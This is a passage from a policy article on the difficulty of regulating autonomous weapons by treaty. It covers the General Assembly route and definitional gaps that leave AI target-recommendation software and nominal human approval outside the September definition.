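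A ban on some autonomous weapons would probably be harder to sustain than the ban on mines. Governments gave up mines that many of their generals thought they could do without, whereas jamming in Ukraine is making onboard guidance more valuable every year. Investigators can photograph a mine as evidence, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreck whether someone approved its attack. If Ukraine joined, it would also have to follow rules that did not bind the army attacking it.

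A treaty among willing states could still influence companies, banks and arms exporters in those states. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, as saying that criminals and armed groups can already buy or build autonomous weapons easily. She expects the weapons to spread. A treaty would not stop someone from building a drone in a garage, but it could make ready-made systems harder to buy.

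Negotiating in the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots suggested before the conference, would be a compromise. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The major powers could take part in such talks but couldn't stop them, though they could still refuse to sign the resulting treaty.

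### Software that recommends targets to people

None of these routes would do much about the systems used in Gaza and at Minab. If a person approves each attack, however briefly they look, the weapon doesn't act "without intervention" by its operator, so it falls outside the September definition. An officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man would count as intervening.

A rule on autonomous weapons could encourage weak approval. If a treaty limited drones that find and attack vehicles by themselves to an hour of flight, an army could add an approval button, have one operator press it for 50 drones, and argue that the limit no longer applied. To prevent this, negotiators would have to define how much a person must know and do before an approval counts. Governments came close to such a rule at the September session, but according to RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian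 delegations removed from the draft a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

A change in wording might extend the definition to targeting software. Aurel Sari notes in the EJIL: Talk! article that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final text covers components "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a separate program may classify it, and any of several drones may attack it. Sari thinks the sensor and the program could then count as parts of an autonomous weapon and might need a legal review. The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one, so this reading is disputed. Even if Sari is right, the definition would cover a platform like Maven when it passes a target to an autonomous drone, but not when it passes the same target, from the same outdated record,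 to an officer.

Much of the harm that campaigners cite also comes from weapons that people still direct. Mother Jones reports UN figures for Sudan, where drones caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, which would probably leave them outside the definition. According to the same article, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. The Political Declaration does apply to such software, but it is voluntary, and Israel has not endorsed it.
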